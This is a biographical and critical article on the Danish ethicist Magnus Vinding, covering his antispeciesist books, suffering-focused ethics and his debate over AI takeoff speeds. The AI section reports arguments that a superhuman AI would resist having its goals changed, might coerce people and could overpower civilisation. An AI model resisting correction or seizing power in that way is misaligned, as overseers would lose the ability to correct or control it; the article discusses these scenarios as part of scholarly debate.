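# Magnus Vinding: Danish writer and co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering

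## Education and the early books on veganism and speciesism

Magnus Vinding is a Danish writer on ethics. He argues that reducing extreme suffering in humans and other animals should come before other moral aims. His main books are *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), *Reasoned Politics* (2022) and *Compassionate Purpose*. In 2020 he and Tobias Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a research organisation. He left it in 2026 to pursue independent research, according to his website.

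A few terms recur throughout his work. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Speciesism means giving a being less moral consideration because of its species. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing and reducing suffering. In a joint introduction to these views, Knutsson and Vinding add that the main worry is usually severe suffering, not mere discomfort. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. An s-risk is a risk of future suffering on a far larger scale than any that has existed so far.

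Vinding first studied at Roskilde University, where he tried physics, geology, psychology, philosophy and the history of science, and earned a teaching certificate in geology. He then took a degree in mathematics at the University of Copenhagen.

### David Pearce and the turn to suffering

In the blog post *Priorities for reducing suffering*, Vinding recalls that eight years earlier he had opposed the suffering-focused views he now defends and had not yet come across the work of the philosopher David Pearce. The post discusses his 2020 book and reappears in his 2022 collection *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, so he must have written it between 2020 and 2022. The time he recalls is therefore somewhere between 2012 and 2014, when his first books came out.

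Pearce wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the founding text of what he calls the Abolitionist Project, which aims to use biotechnology to end suffering throughout the living world and then create ever better states of happiness. Vinding describes his younger mind as "optimistic" and credits Pearce's work with leading it, "gradually, albeit very slowly", to put suffering first. The promise of happiness seems to have mattered, because an optimist could accept a programme that offered it more readily than a demand only to attend to suffering. Brian Tomasik, an essayist on animal and insect suffering, has written that *The Hedonistic Imperative* was also a key factor in his own focus on suffering.

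Vinding disagrees with Pearce on strategy. In the post that acknowledges his debt to Pearce, he mostly argues against making the Abolitionist Project a top priority. He thinks progress is limited by people's willingness to reduce suffering, which better technology would do little to increase. He also thinks that the worst possible futures account for most of the expected suffering, and that finishing the project a century sooner would do little to prevent them. He nonetheless dedicated his 2018 book to Pearce.

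Vinding's Goodreads page lists four other influences: Tomasik; Simon Knutsson, his co-author on the introduction to suffering-focused ethics; Jamie Mayerfeld, a political scientist who wrote *Suffering and Moral Responsibility*; and Oscar Horta, a moral philosopher who writes on animals and is the most important of the four for the early books.

### The books up to 2018

- 2012: *Free Will: An Examination of Human Freedom*
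- 2014: *Why We Should Go Vegan*; *The Simple Case for Going Vegan*; *Why "Happy Meat" Is Always Wrong*
- 2015: *Speciesism: Why It Is Wrong and the Implications of Rejecting It*
- 2016: *Reflections on Intelligence*
- 2017: *You Are Them*
- 2018: *Effective Altruism: How Can We Best Help Others?*; *In Defense of Nuance*; *The Nature of Mathematics Given Physicalism*

Goodreads and Apple Books list the same year for every title they both date. The year for *Reflections on Intelligence* comes only from Goodreads, and the years for *Free Will*, the "happy meat" essay, *In Defense of Nuance* and the book on mathematics come only from Apple Books. Vinding reissued some titles, so they also have later dates; *Speciesism*, for example, has a 2019 edition.

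Vinding published at least some of these books himself. The paperback of his first vegan book came out through CreateSpace, a self-publishing service, and the library site behind Rambling Readers' entry for *The Simple Case For Going Vegan* lists him as the publisher. *Effective Altruism* carries the imprint Ratio Ethica. The arguments in these books therefore did not go through journal review or an academic press, though well-known philosophers endorsed some of them. Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*, called the first vegan book "an excellent concise statement of the arguments".

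### The case for going vegan

The 66-page *Why We Should Go Vegan* (Vinding, 2014) examines how raising and eating animals affects human health, environmental pollution, the risk of spreading disease, and the animals themselves. In each area, Vinding finds many reasons to stop and no good reason to continue. He concludes that people have a strong ethical obligation to go vegan.

Poor health, pollution and disease harm humans, so even a reader who gives animals no moral weight can accept those parts of the case, which widens the audience considerably. But this also makes most of the case depend on the facts of farming. If a farm polluted little, bred no diseases and sold wholesome meat, only the objection on behalf of the animals would remain. If it also treated its animals well, that objection would have to be to using and killing them at all, which is awkward to argue from a list of bad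 consequences.

*The Simple Case for Going Vegan*, from the same year, instead presents two arguments. The first derives veganism from an ethical principle that Vinding believes everyone already holds. The second derives it from the rejection of unjustified discrimination, in particular from a commitment not to treat individuals worse because of their outward appearance. He devoted a book to the second argument the following year.

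### The argument against speciesism

Vinding restated the case of *Speciesism* in a chapter of Vinding's *Effective Altruism* (2018), which sends readers back to his earlier work for the longer version. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Equal interests deserve equal weight. What entitles an individual to moral concern is that individual's sentience.
2. Many nonhuman animals are sentient, and we have no good reason to think their pain is generally milder than ours.
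3. No mental ability justifies giving animals less weight, since for any ability we pick, some humans lack it, and hardly anyone thinks those humans matter less.
4. Outward appearance does not justify it either.
5. So discrimination by species is no more defensible than discrimination by race or sex.

Vinding calls the opening principle impartiality and defends it as a matter of consistency. He writes that counting the same amount of suffering differently depending on where it occurs is like holding that 2 + 2 makes 4 in one head but perhaps not in another. The comparison is too quick, because someone who gives extra weight to their own child's pain thinks the relationship is a reason to do so, which is not an arithmetical error. The dispute over speciesism largely depends on whether they could be right.

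He is more careful about the intensity of animal pain. He questions the common view that humans feel more because they have bigger brains, noting that children have smaller brains than adults and do not seem to feel pain less. More than half the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which appears to contribute little or nothing to conscious experience, while the structures that do seem to matter for pain occur in all vertebrates. He also cites an evolutionary suggestion by the biologist Richard Dawkins that a less intelligent species might need "a massive wallop of pain" to learn what to avoid, whereas a more intelligent one can work it out.

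Dawkins offers a plausible explanation but no measurements. The rest of the evidence shows that brain size is a poor guide to how much a fish suffers, but it falls well short of showing that a fish suffers as much as a person. Vinding does not need that stronger claim, because he argues that even if smaller brains did produce duller pain, this would not justify ignoring it. He points to children born without cerebral hemispheres, whose basic interests nobody proposes to sacrifice for someone else's trivial ones.

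Vinding's argument rests mainly on comparing animals with humans of similar mental capacities. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, a name that Ross (2020), in a doctoral thesis, calls unfortunate. In Singer's version, as Ross presents it, anyone looking for a morally relevant property that every human has must set the bar so low that "no human being lacks it", and some animals will then have it too. A more demanding property, such as language or planning for the future, excludes infants and some disabled people as well as pigs. Vinding also argues that intelligence cannot be our real reason for discounting animals, since we never apply the intelligence test to humans, and he thinks we appeal to it only afterwards.

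Vinding argues that we accept killing cows for food because of "bodyism", discrimination based on the kind of body a being has. We would never find it acceptable, he says, to kill a being with a human body and a cow's mind for food, yet we cite cows' minds as the excuse for killing them. He concludes that the body must be making the difference, even though almost everyone agrees that it should not matter.

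Some psychological evidence supports him. He cites work led by Lucius Caviola at Oxford in which people valued individuals of some species less, even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about intelligence and sentience. In another study he cites, people attributed weaker minds to animals they regard as food, and more so when they expected to eat meat soon. Caviola's finding fits Vinding's diagnosis well, but it would fit equally well if people were acting on a considered belief that humans owe one another something special. The example of a human with a cow's mind doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

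Vinding, like Horta, often includes the word "unjustified" in his definition of speciesism. Speciesism is then wrong by stipulation, but whether our treatment of animals is speciesist remains open. The argument needs the premises above with either definition.

### Farms and wild animals

Vinding concludes that animal farming should be abolished. He argues that just as a person who rejects racism cannot keep other humans as property, let alone eat them, a person who rejects speciesism cannot do so with animals. He gives particular attention to fish, which people kill in greater numbers than any other vertebrates, usually without even pretending to treat them humanely.

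He then goes much further than most vegans. By his figures, more than 99.99 percent of sentient vertebrates are nonhuman, and the great majority of those live in the wild, where they suffer from hunger, parasites and disease. He argues that since we think we should help starving humans even when we did nothing to cause the famine, denying wild animals the same concern is discrimination by species. He mentions Pearce's proposal to regulate the fertility of wild species and manage nature reserves as a kind of welfare state, but his own, more modest recommendations are to fund research and spread the idea that suffering in nature matters.

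In *Notes on the Utility of Anti-Speciesist Advocacy* (2017), Vinding writes that wild vertebrates outnumber farmed animals by about a thousand to one. Even if only one in ten of them lived as badly as the average animal on a factory farm, nature would contain about a hundred times as many very bad lives as farming does. In reply to critics who say that nobody knows how to help wild animals, he argues that an almost exclusive focus on farm animals would make sense only if they were a thousand times easier to help, which he does not consider a reasonable assumption.

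This reply is weaker than it looks. Campaigners can get a cage banned, but most suffering in nature has no known remedy, and a ratio of a thousand is not absurd when only one of the two problems has a working remedy. Vinding's better point is that nobody has to choose, because people who campaign against speciesism are arguing for both groups at once.

### The mosquito and the elephant

In the 2017 notes, Vinding responds to the objection that the argument implies a mosquito matters as much as an elephant. He first replies that it does not, because the principle covers equal interests, and two animals may have very unequal ones. He points out that people who oppose all discrimination among humans can still hold that a fetus and an adult differ in moral value, because the traits of the individual count. Similarly, if an elephant can suffer in ways that a mosquito cannot, an antispeciesist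 may save the elephant.

Vinding considers extra concern for small creatures one of the strengths of antispeciesism, since people badly underrate them. Small animals are numerous, which makes caring about them inconvenient, and they look nothing like us. Size itself also seems to bias us, and he invites readers to compare their sympathy for a chimpanzee with their sympathy for a chimpanzee the size of an ant. He estimates that there are about ten quintillion (10^19) insects in the world. Some critics would rather count neurons than individuals. Vinding does not endorse neuron counts as a measure of moral value, but he replies that insects come out ahead on that measure too, with perhaps a hundred times as many neurons in total as humanity.

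Ten quintillion insects is more than a billion for every human alive. Even if an insect has only a one in a hundred chance of being sentient, and its pain counts for a thousandth of ours, insects would still outweigh humanity by more than ten thousand to one. Vinding seems content to accept this result. Others will see it as evidence of a mistake, either in adding up tiny interests across creatures or in assigning numbers to insect experience that nobody can check. The principle of equal interests cannot settle the matter, because it does not specify how strong an insect's interests are.

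### The defence from human kinship

Vinding considers the literature in favour of speciesism "surprisingly thin and weak". The way philosophers treat such arguments may explain why. *Slandering Speciesism*, a philosophical defence of the special standing of humans, criticises most theorists for mentioning human kinship only to dismiss it with derision. The Prindle Institute's *Why Speciesism Is Not a Prejudice* likewise describes the opposing view as almost an article of faith in applied ethics, and denies that the rationale for favouring humans is the same as the one racists give.

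*Slandering Speciesism* challenges the weakest part of Vinding's case. It argues that we owe moral equality to all members of a species if some of them can enter into agreements with us and make claims on us, even if others cannot. Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities are then our equals because of the kind of being they are, so comparing them with animals of similar mental capacities no longer undermines speciesism. The rule is neutral between species, so intelligent visitors from another planet would qualify, along with their infants. Racism fails the test because every race includes people who can make claims on others. The rule also explains why we would protect the human body with a cow's mind. We would take it to be one of us, and its appearance would only be our evidence for that.

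Vinding can answer with his principle of impartiality. If individuals deserve moral concern because they themselves are sentient, their relatives' talents are irrelevant. An infant's pain is bad because of how it feels to the infant, and it would be just as bad if no adult human had ever made a contract. I find it hard to see how a defender of kinship could deny this about pain, whatever they say about rights or equal standing.

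The defence also concedes a lot. *Slandering Speciesism* denies that animals are morally equal to humans but leaves open "a great range of possibilities short of moral equality". Factory farming makes animals suffer severely to satisfy a human taste for meat, and a being can rank well below humans and still have a decisive moral claim against this treatment. Milligan's *Speciesism as a Variety of Anthropocentrism* shows that whether speciesism is defensible is a largely separate question from how humans may treat animals. He accepts that speciesism is a prejudice, yet argues that an appeal to shared humanity can form part of a case against intrusive animal experiments, because humans have mistreated animals too badly to keep any moral authority to sacrifice them.

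Vinding's conclusions about wild animals are much less secure than his conclusions about farming. His claim that we should help wild animals as we would help starving strangers depends on the two having nearly equal claims to our help. If kinship gives humans even a moderately stronger claim to one another's help, the duty to wild animals shrinks, though it need not disappear.

### Advocacy

*Animal Advocates Should Focus On Antispeciesism, Not Veganism* (Vinding, 2016) turns the argument into advice for campaigners. Vinding argues that veganism covers only the harm that humans do to animals, so it leaves out the natural suffering of animals in the wild. There are also strong economic and public health reasons to move away from animal farming, since raising a whole animal for its flesh is inefficient and farms breed resistant bacteria and new diseases. They are close to the human-centred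 grounds of his 2014 book, but he now treats them as a reason to work on something else. Because these pressures may bring about a nearly vegan world anyway, he thinks advocates can do more good by challenging speciesism, which would persist after the slaughterhouses closed.

Vinding's case depends on people being receptive to arguments against speciesism, and his evidence for this is slight. Horta gave talks to Spanish high school students and handed out questionnaires. Most of those attending accepted the arguments against speciesism, and they resisted both these arguments and veganism more when the talk began with veganism. The charity Vegan Outreach tested four booklets in 2016, and the one on speciesism reduced the consumption of animal products the most, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who have just heard a persuasive speaker don't represent the general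 public, and agreeing with an argument on a questionnaire requires no change in behavior. Vinding asks for larger replications and claims only that the message against speciesism does about as well as the traditional ones.

Another of his reasons is that new kinds of sentient beings, such as biologically engineered brains, may come into existence and could become the victims of "a whole new kind of factory farming". People who had already learned to disregard species membership might find it easier to extend their concern to these beings.

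## Effective altruism, the Foundational Research Institute and the dispute over AI

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a suffering-focused research group that became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020. Vinding shared its aim of reducing future suffering but disagreed about artificial intelligence with some of the people who wrote for it. The dispute centred on the intelligence explosion, often called "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself so fast that it soon far outstrips the rest of the world.

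In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Lukas Gloor argued that machines could plausibly reach human-level intelligence this century and might then become vastly superhuman, perhaps in less than a year. He argued that such a system would be indifferent to our well-being unless its makers took great care, and that it would resist attempts to change its goals. He concluded that people who want to improve the future should try to influence those goals in advance. He thought this also applied to people mainly concerned with suffering, because some of the possible outcomes contain a great deal of it.

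Not all of FRI's writers expected a sudden jump. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, on FRI's site by 2017, considers whether a gradual "soft takeoff" is more likely and replies to arguments for a fast takeoff by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). It still treats AI ethics and policy as a very important field for altruists, so a writer could doubt a fast takeoff and still put AI first.

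Vinding's only known ties to FRI are discussions with its researchers. FRI funded the research behind Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017), which examines one of Vinding's books. CLR's blog also has Baumann's *Tool use and intelligence*, a conversation with Gloor that touches on Vinding's views and links to his reply. None of these texts mentions a job, internship or grant from FRI, so it is unclear whether he ever had one.

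### Effective altruism and the "values cause"

Vinding's *Effective Altruism: How Can We Best Help Others?* (2018) addresses the movement's central question and counts every sentient being among the "others", in line with his case against speciesism. His *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world* argues for more research into how best to help. Someone who wants to reduce suffering may start with human poverty, then learn about factory farming and conclude that it is more pressing. He thinks that if one new consideration can overturn a priority, altruists should look for more such considerations before they commit themselves.

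Vinding had already proposed his own priority, values, in his January 2017 essay *Reasons to Focus on Values as Our Main Cause*. He recalled that he once did not care about ethics, then became a classical utilitarian, weighing happiness against suffering, and later moved towards negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimise suffering. Arguments had changed his mind, and he expected them to change other people's. He also suspected that new technologies tend to arrive whatever anyone does, while how people use them depends more on their values.

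Vinding argues in the essay that if we are 90 percent sure of our fundamental values, we cannot be more than 90 percent sure of any project we derive from them, so we should promote the values themselves. This does not follow, because rival sets of values can recommend the same project. Someone unsure whether suffering matters more than happiness can still be very sure that preventing a famine is good.

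He applied the same reasoning to AI safety. Researchers worried about how to give a powerful AI good values, but he thought the question of what good values are, which philosophers do not agree on, had to come first. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the problem as purely technical. But if an AI might soon be able to resist correction, keeping it correctable is urgent precisely because we have not settled our values.

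### *Reflections on Intelligence*

Vinding's main objection to the case for AI goes back to *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016). People use "intelligence" to mean both individual cognitive ability, roughly what an IQ test measures, and the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition that the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from about 70 others. Vinding thinks people conflate the two in many predictions about AI. They conclude that a machine that gets better at thinking will also get better at achieving almost anything.

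He argues that in humans the second ability depends on a huge collection of tools. Sotala's categories include the brain's specialised processes and the body parts that work with them, such as vocal cords; physical devices; the language and ideas we learn from other people; and an economy that lets people buy laptops that nobody could build alone.

Vinding illustrates this by comparing a tribe of thirty humans with a tribe of thirty chimpanzees. Without inherited knowledge, he writes, the two tribes "rule the Earth about equally little". Humans differ in their capacity to accumulate information, especially through language. This capacity achieves little in one person but an enormous amount when millions cooperate over generations.

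If he is right, an AI with the mind of one human has reached no special threshold, because one human alone can do very little. To overpower humanity, it would have to match the capabilities of a whole society, and the easiest way to gain those capabilities would be to cooperate with that society. It would also need know-how that nobody has written down, such as how to work the controls on an oil rig. Vinding thinks most of this can be learned only by trial and error.

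Sotala considered this the most compelling statement yet of a case that Robin Hanson and J Storrs Hall had made earlier, but he offered two replies. First, he argued that unwritten know-how is largely pattern recognition, which machines were quickly learning. Google had used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to improve power efficiency by 15 percent in data centres that its engineers had already optimised heavily. Second, he argued that businesses would reorganise themselves around AI and install more sensors, until much of the old human know-how became obsolete.

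In his second reply, he accepts that AIs would at first do best by trading with people. But if they thought a thousand times faster than humans, a job that seemed to take another AI an hour would seem to take a human about a month and a half. The AIs would come to trade mostly with one another, and their community could outgrow humanity even if no single AI ever dominated the rest. Hall had imagined such a community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade.

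This second reply limits what Vinding's argument can establish. He gives good reasons to doubt that one machine could outpace civilisation, but a civilisation made up largely of machines could still outpace humans. Sotala acknowledges that the physical world would slow such a civilisation down, since even very fast minds have to wait for things to be manufactured.

### The exchange with Baumann and Gloor

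The conversation between Baumann, who later co-founded CRS with Vinding, and Gloor began with the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. Baumann took a position close to Vinding's. He credited weapons and thousands of years of cultural evolution for our advantage, and he expected machines to surpass humans in one field after another rather than in everything at once. Even so, he gave a "decent probability" to a smarter-than-human AI achieving dominance, perhaps by coercing people into doing what it could not do itself.

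Gloor pointed out that early humans drove large animals to extinction on several continents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small tribes had little power. He mainly argued that tools multiply the advantage of being clever. A superintelligence in the Stone Age might run out of electricity before it achieved anything, while one in a computerised society would find powerful tools everywhere, so a quick takeover becomes more likely as technology advances. He added that chimpanzees would achieve little even in a society that did its best to educate them, and that people with access to the same tools differ greatly in what they achieve, citing the mathematician John von Neumann, whose work a person with an average brain could not have done.

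Vinding answered in a July 2017 blog post, *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (Vinding, 2017). He agrees that innate differences matter and denies ever having said otherwise, but he rejects the idea of intelligence as a single thing that controls all the other tools. The abilities of a brain or a computer program are tools too, he argues, so it is "tools all the way down". He compares intelligence to a country's gross domestic product (GDP), a single number that predicts a great deal but sums up countless separate activities. Nobody expects GDP to explode once it passes a certain level, and he sees no more reason to expect this of intelligence.

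He also drew the opposite conclusion from Gloor about technology. In a more advanced society, he argued, a would-be conqueror faces more capable rivals and has more technology to master, and people will probably know more about the dangers of AI. Vinding doubted that von Neumann, a mathematical genius who reportedly favoured bombing an enemy at once, had the right mind for taking over the world. He thought a successful politician might be a better model.

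That answer misses part of Gloor's point. An intelligence explosion requires an AI that is extremely good at AI research, whether or not it has political skill, and von Neumann is a good example of how much difference a better mind can make to research. Vinding therefore needs a separate reason to think that brilliant research would not lead to runaway growth.

### The 2018 critique

A year later, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding (2018) quotes Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph and replies to each one. He argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and we would have no more energy than before. By his figures, most machines and power technologies already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so nobody can double their efficiency more than a couple of times. People could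 still build more of them, but that takes materials, transport and energy as well as ideas.

Gloor had imagined running a hundred computer copies of each of the best AI scientists, fast enough to do years of research in days. Vinding doubts that such a team could have produced the hardware behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, even twice as fast, because someone would still have had to mine the materials, ship them and assemble the machines. He adds that engineers already use their best computers to design better ones, and that this has led to steady growth rather than an explosion.

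His other objections concern the kind of AI Gloor describes. Gloor warned that researchers would have to get a superintelligent system's goals right on the first try. Vinding replies that weaker versions would come first, and that programmers would direct each new ability as they developed it. He also considers it extremely hard to build a system with many abilities that all serve one fixed goal. He concludes that Gloor's reasoning does not make it likely that a self-improving AI will overpower civilisation, counting any probability above about one in a thousand as likely.

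His chess example is less convincing. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 800, and the highest human rating at the time was 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600, and infers that the best humans are surprisingly close to the limit. He suggests that the same may hold for many complex skills, including dealing with other people. But under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. If the best human negotiators were that far below the limit, a machine near that limit would nearly always get its way.

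Some of his evidence is also out of date. In 2018 he listed meaningful conversation and learning quickly from a few examples among the things computers could not do, but language models now do both.

The argument from physical bottlenecks has held up better, though it is strongest against explosive growth in hardware, because better algorithms can run on existing machines. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from the 2016 book that he has since revised, Vinding replies that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. The disagreement is then about how much more capable AI could become before that happened, which we cannot infer from the efficiency of engines and power plants.

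### Two models of growth

In November 2022 Vinding restated the dispute as a choice between two simplified models. In the first, human cognitive ability is by far the main limit on technological progress, so growth will explode once machines surpass it. In the second, which he prefers, cognitive ability is one important limit among many, so machines will keep overtaking people at one task after another, as they have for decades, and growth will stay roughly on its current path.

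He supports the second model mainly with figures on growth:

- The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year on average in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. At the first rate it doubles in about 14 years, and at the second in about 23.
- It has doubled roughly three times since 1960, and growth is now slower than at the start. In earlier history, he says, three doublings always brought faster growth.
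- The fastest supercomputer has only about a tenth of the power that the trend from 1993 to 2013 would have predicted.
- Electric motors, hydroelectric plants and several other key technologies already work at around 90 percent efficiency.

Computers became superhuman at more and more tasks during the same decades. If human thinking were the main bottleneck, he argues, growth should have sped up as machines took over more of it. He did not dismiss the possibility that self-improving AI will make the economy double in less than a year, but he put the chance at under 20 percent. He calls each piece of evidence weak on its own.

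The most persistent critic in the comments accepted much of the second model and still expected explosive growth. The critic argued that in the past, a larger economy supported more people, who had more ideas, which made the economy larger again. Falling birth rates broke this loop, which may explain the slowdown. AI could restore it, because a richer economy could build more AI researchers. A human takes about twenty years to train, but people could copy a capable AI or build a skilled robot in days. The slow growth of robotics so far would be a poor guide to what happens once robots outperform human workers.

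Another commenter disputed the claim about physical limits. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump could deliver about thirty units of heat for each unit of energy it uses, while current ones deliver about four. Crushing rock is only about 1 percent efficient, and computing could in principle become about 100,000 times more efficient. Vinding replied that he had never meant his examples to represent all technologies.

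He called the idea of AI researchers restoring the loop by far the most plausible route to explosive growth, but still thought it unlikely. He argued that population cannot explain the whole slowdown, since innovations per person have also declined, and US productivity growth has weakened although the number of researchers has risen. A vast workforce of machines would need vast amounts of hardware and energy, and building the machines gets harder as efficiency gains run out. He also saw no reason for a sudden break, since machines already do much of the work that drives growth, and he expected their share to keep rising gradually.

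His critic has the stronger argument on this last point. As long as a research project needs people for some of its steps, those steps can limit its speed, however fast the computers are. Growth could therefore stay slow through decades of partial automation and speed up only when machines can do nearly everything. The record since 1960 fits that account about as well as it fits Vinding's. His doubts about hardware and energy are the stronger part of his case, and they do not depend on the historical trend.

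In April 2022, Vinding posted *Against the "smarts fetish"*. The "fetish" in the title is an excessive regard for cleverness. The post was one of his more popular ones with effective altruists.

### What he thinks altruists should do about AI

In his blog post *Effective altruism and common sense*, Vinding writes that the movement is not "at all wrong" to focus strongly on AI. But he objects that Bostrom's book, which likened humanity to children playing with a bomb, made a sudden intelligence explosion the standard scenario, and that people then analysed its consequences in detail without sufficiently testing whether it was plausible. *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* argues that even if AI will dominate the future, technical work on fast-takeoff scenarios is not necessarily the best way to prevent bad outcomes. If power will be spread across many systems, Vinding would give more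 attention to political institutions, norms and values.

In a later post, *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding applies this outlook to proposals for halting AI development. He says he does not oppose campaigning for a pause, but he doubts that it is among the best ways to reduce suffering. Much of the debate assumes that the future will be good if humans keep control and bad if they lose it. Vinding considers it about equally urgent to prevent horrific outcomes under human control and under AI control. He cites Brian Tomasik, who put only a 52 percent probability on human-controlled AI leading to less suffering than uncontrolled AI.

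### The argument after recent progress

Vinding wrote all the main essays in this dispute before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. He added an appendix to the 2022 essay in March 2023 and last updated it in September 2024. In it, he predicted that the relative pace of improvement in large AI models would probably slow within a few years because of rising costs, limits on computer memory and a shortage of good training data.

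More recent measurements are evidence against that forecast. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, or increases roughly tenfold each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and METR found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

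Several competing companies have made rapid progress at about the same time, which fits Vinding's picture of distributed development better than it fits one system suddenly leaving the rest behind. These results also come from software tasks, which do not measure economic growth, the subject of his central prediction. But rapid progress across many firms leaves much less time for the gradual adjustment he expected, and it brings Sotala's scenario of a fast-growing community of AIs closer.

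Vinding may have become more open to rapid change. In May 2026 he wrote of possible "fast and consequential changes" in the relatively near future. This could mean fast progress by many systems at once, and he does not appear to have withdrawn his argument against an explosion in a single system.

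## The books on reducing suffering, 2020 to 2026

Vinding presents his three main books as a series. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* covers the moral foundations of reducing suffering, *Reasoned Politics* covers the political side, and *Compassionate Purpose* covers the personal side.

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Vinding defends the modest claim that reducing suffering should, in practice, come before adding happiness to lives that are already going well. He also defends the much stronger claim that minimising extreme suffering matters more than anything else. He says readers can accept the modest claim and reject the stronger one, which matters because most of the well-known objections apply only to the stronger claim.

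By suffering he means a feeling that is bad overall at a given moment. An ache within an otherwise pleasant experience doesn't count.

### Five asymmetries

The book opens with five ways in which happiness and suffering fail to mirror each other:

- We have strong reasons not to create a miserable life, but no comparable reason to create a happy one.
- The worst suffering is far worse than the greatest happiness is good.
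- Suffering is easier to bring about. A single fall can cause lifelong pain, but no single event can guarantee lifelong pleasure.
- Suffering is urgent. We send an ambulance to someone in agony, not to someone who is content but could be ecstatic.
- People agree more readily about which kinds of suffering to prevent than about which kinds of happiness to promote.

To support the claim about new lives, Vinding borrows an example from Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino. A traveller can fly to a planet where 1,000 beings live in misery and help them, or fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings. Many people would help the miserable first. This could be a preference for those who already exist, so Vinding adds a reversed case. He thinks most people would rather see a thousand happy lives turn miserable than add a million miserable lives. In these judgments, future misery seems to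 count fully but future happiness does not.

To compare the best and worst experiences, he imagines an offer of ten years of maximal bliss in exchange for some time in the worst possible suffering. Anyone who declines feels neutral and untroubled instead. Hardly anyone would accept ten years of the suffering, and many people would decline whatever the terms. Some might accept an hour, and a few might accept a whole day. Even these few want ten years of bliss, or about 3,650 days, for one day of agony.

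The ratio is very high but finite. Anyone who accepts the day of agony believes that enough happiness can outweigh the worst suffering, which the stronger claim denies. A classical utilitarian could accept the figure and give agony an enormous weight. Vinding replies that people who accept the offer have not yet felt the suffering, and that while suffering they would judge that nothing could make up for it. He then has to show why that later judgement should prevail.

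He also explores a more radical idea, found in Epicurus, Schopenhauer and some Buddhist traditions, that happiness is valuable mainly because it is free of suffering. In its pure version, bliss, quiet contentment and dreamless sleep all have zero value, and every other state has negative value. A milder version ranks bliss above contentment but never lets it compensate for suffering. Vinding shows how to express this by assigning negative real numbers to suffering and, to happiness, infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. However many infinitesimals we add together, the total never cancels even a mild pain.

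### Happiness for some, suffering for others

Vinding's case against buying happiness with other people's suffering depends on comparing two situations:

1. It is wrong to torture one person to entertain a crowd, however large the crowd and however much it enjoys the show.
2. It could be right to torture one person if this were the only way to save many others from worse torture.
3. The act is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the benefit. Preventing agony can justify inflicting it, but giving pleasure to people who are already well off cannot.

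Because a reader might object that the crowd's pleasure is sadistic and deserves no weight, Vinding also offers a version in which the people who benefit know nothing about the victim. He thinks the verdict stays the same. He also cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's "compensation principle", according to which benefits to one person who is already well off cannot make up for another's burdens. But he acknowledges that Parfit also thought the good lives of some people could compensate for some bad lives.

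In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city of extraordinarily happy people depends on the misery of one child locked in a basement. Vinding asks whether we would create such a city, and answers no.

The principle is harder to apply to risk. People drive to concerts and beaches for fun, and a few of these trips leave a stranger in agony. Almost nobody thinks this makes all leisure travel wrong. A defender could say that the strangers accept similar risks for their own benefit, or that a life without outings would also contain suffering. The first answer does not cover animals on the road, and the second makes the principle much less strict than the torture example suggests.

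### The most intense suffering

Vinding calls his central idea the "principle of sympathy for intense suffering". It goes roughly like this:

1. Some suffering is so intense that the person cannot consent to it, however hard they try, and judges that no good could outweigh it.
2. Other people, in a happy state, may judge that their happiness does outweigh such suffering.
3. When these judgements conflict, we should side with those who are worst off.
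4. Preventing such suffering should therefore be our highest priority.

His most striking example is Dax Cowart, a pilot who suffered severe burns to two thirds of his skin in a 1973 gas explosion. Cowart repeatedly asked to die, but doctors treated him against his will for 14 months. He later earned a law degree, married and described himself as happy, yet still wished he had died rather than gone through the treatment.

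Cowart held to his view long after he recovered, which answers the suspicion that people in agony cannot think straight. But if calm reflection counts, so do the views of survivors who are glad that someone kept them alive. If only the judgement made during the agony counts, Cowart's later opinion adds nothing. Vinding's principle treats the judgement of the person in agony as decisive, and someone who does not already sympathise with that position has little reason to accept step three.

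He also offers a version for moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are objectively true. He argues that anyone in extreme suffering directly perceives that it ought not to exist. To show that this gives other people a reason to act, he points out that we cannot feel our own future pain now any more than we can feel a stranger's. If we have reason to spare our future selves, he sees no good ground for ignoring the stranger. He admits that only experience can finally confirm his premises, which leaves him with little to say to someone who has suffered terribly and still disagrees.

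### Toby Ord's objections

Ord (2013), in *Why I'm not a negative utilitarian*, tried to dissuade friends in effective altruism from views of this kind. He distinguished four: only suffering counts; happiness counts but never outweighs any suffering; there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh; and suffering counts for more than happiness. Vinding's stronger claim is closest to the third. Vinding (2022) answered nearly every paragraph of the essay in *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, which CRS published that May.

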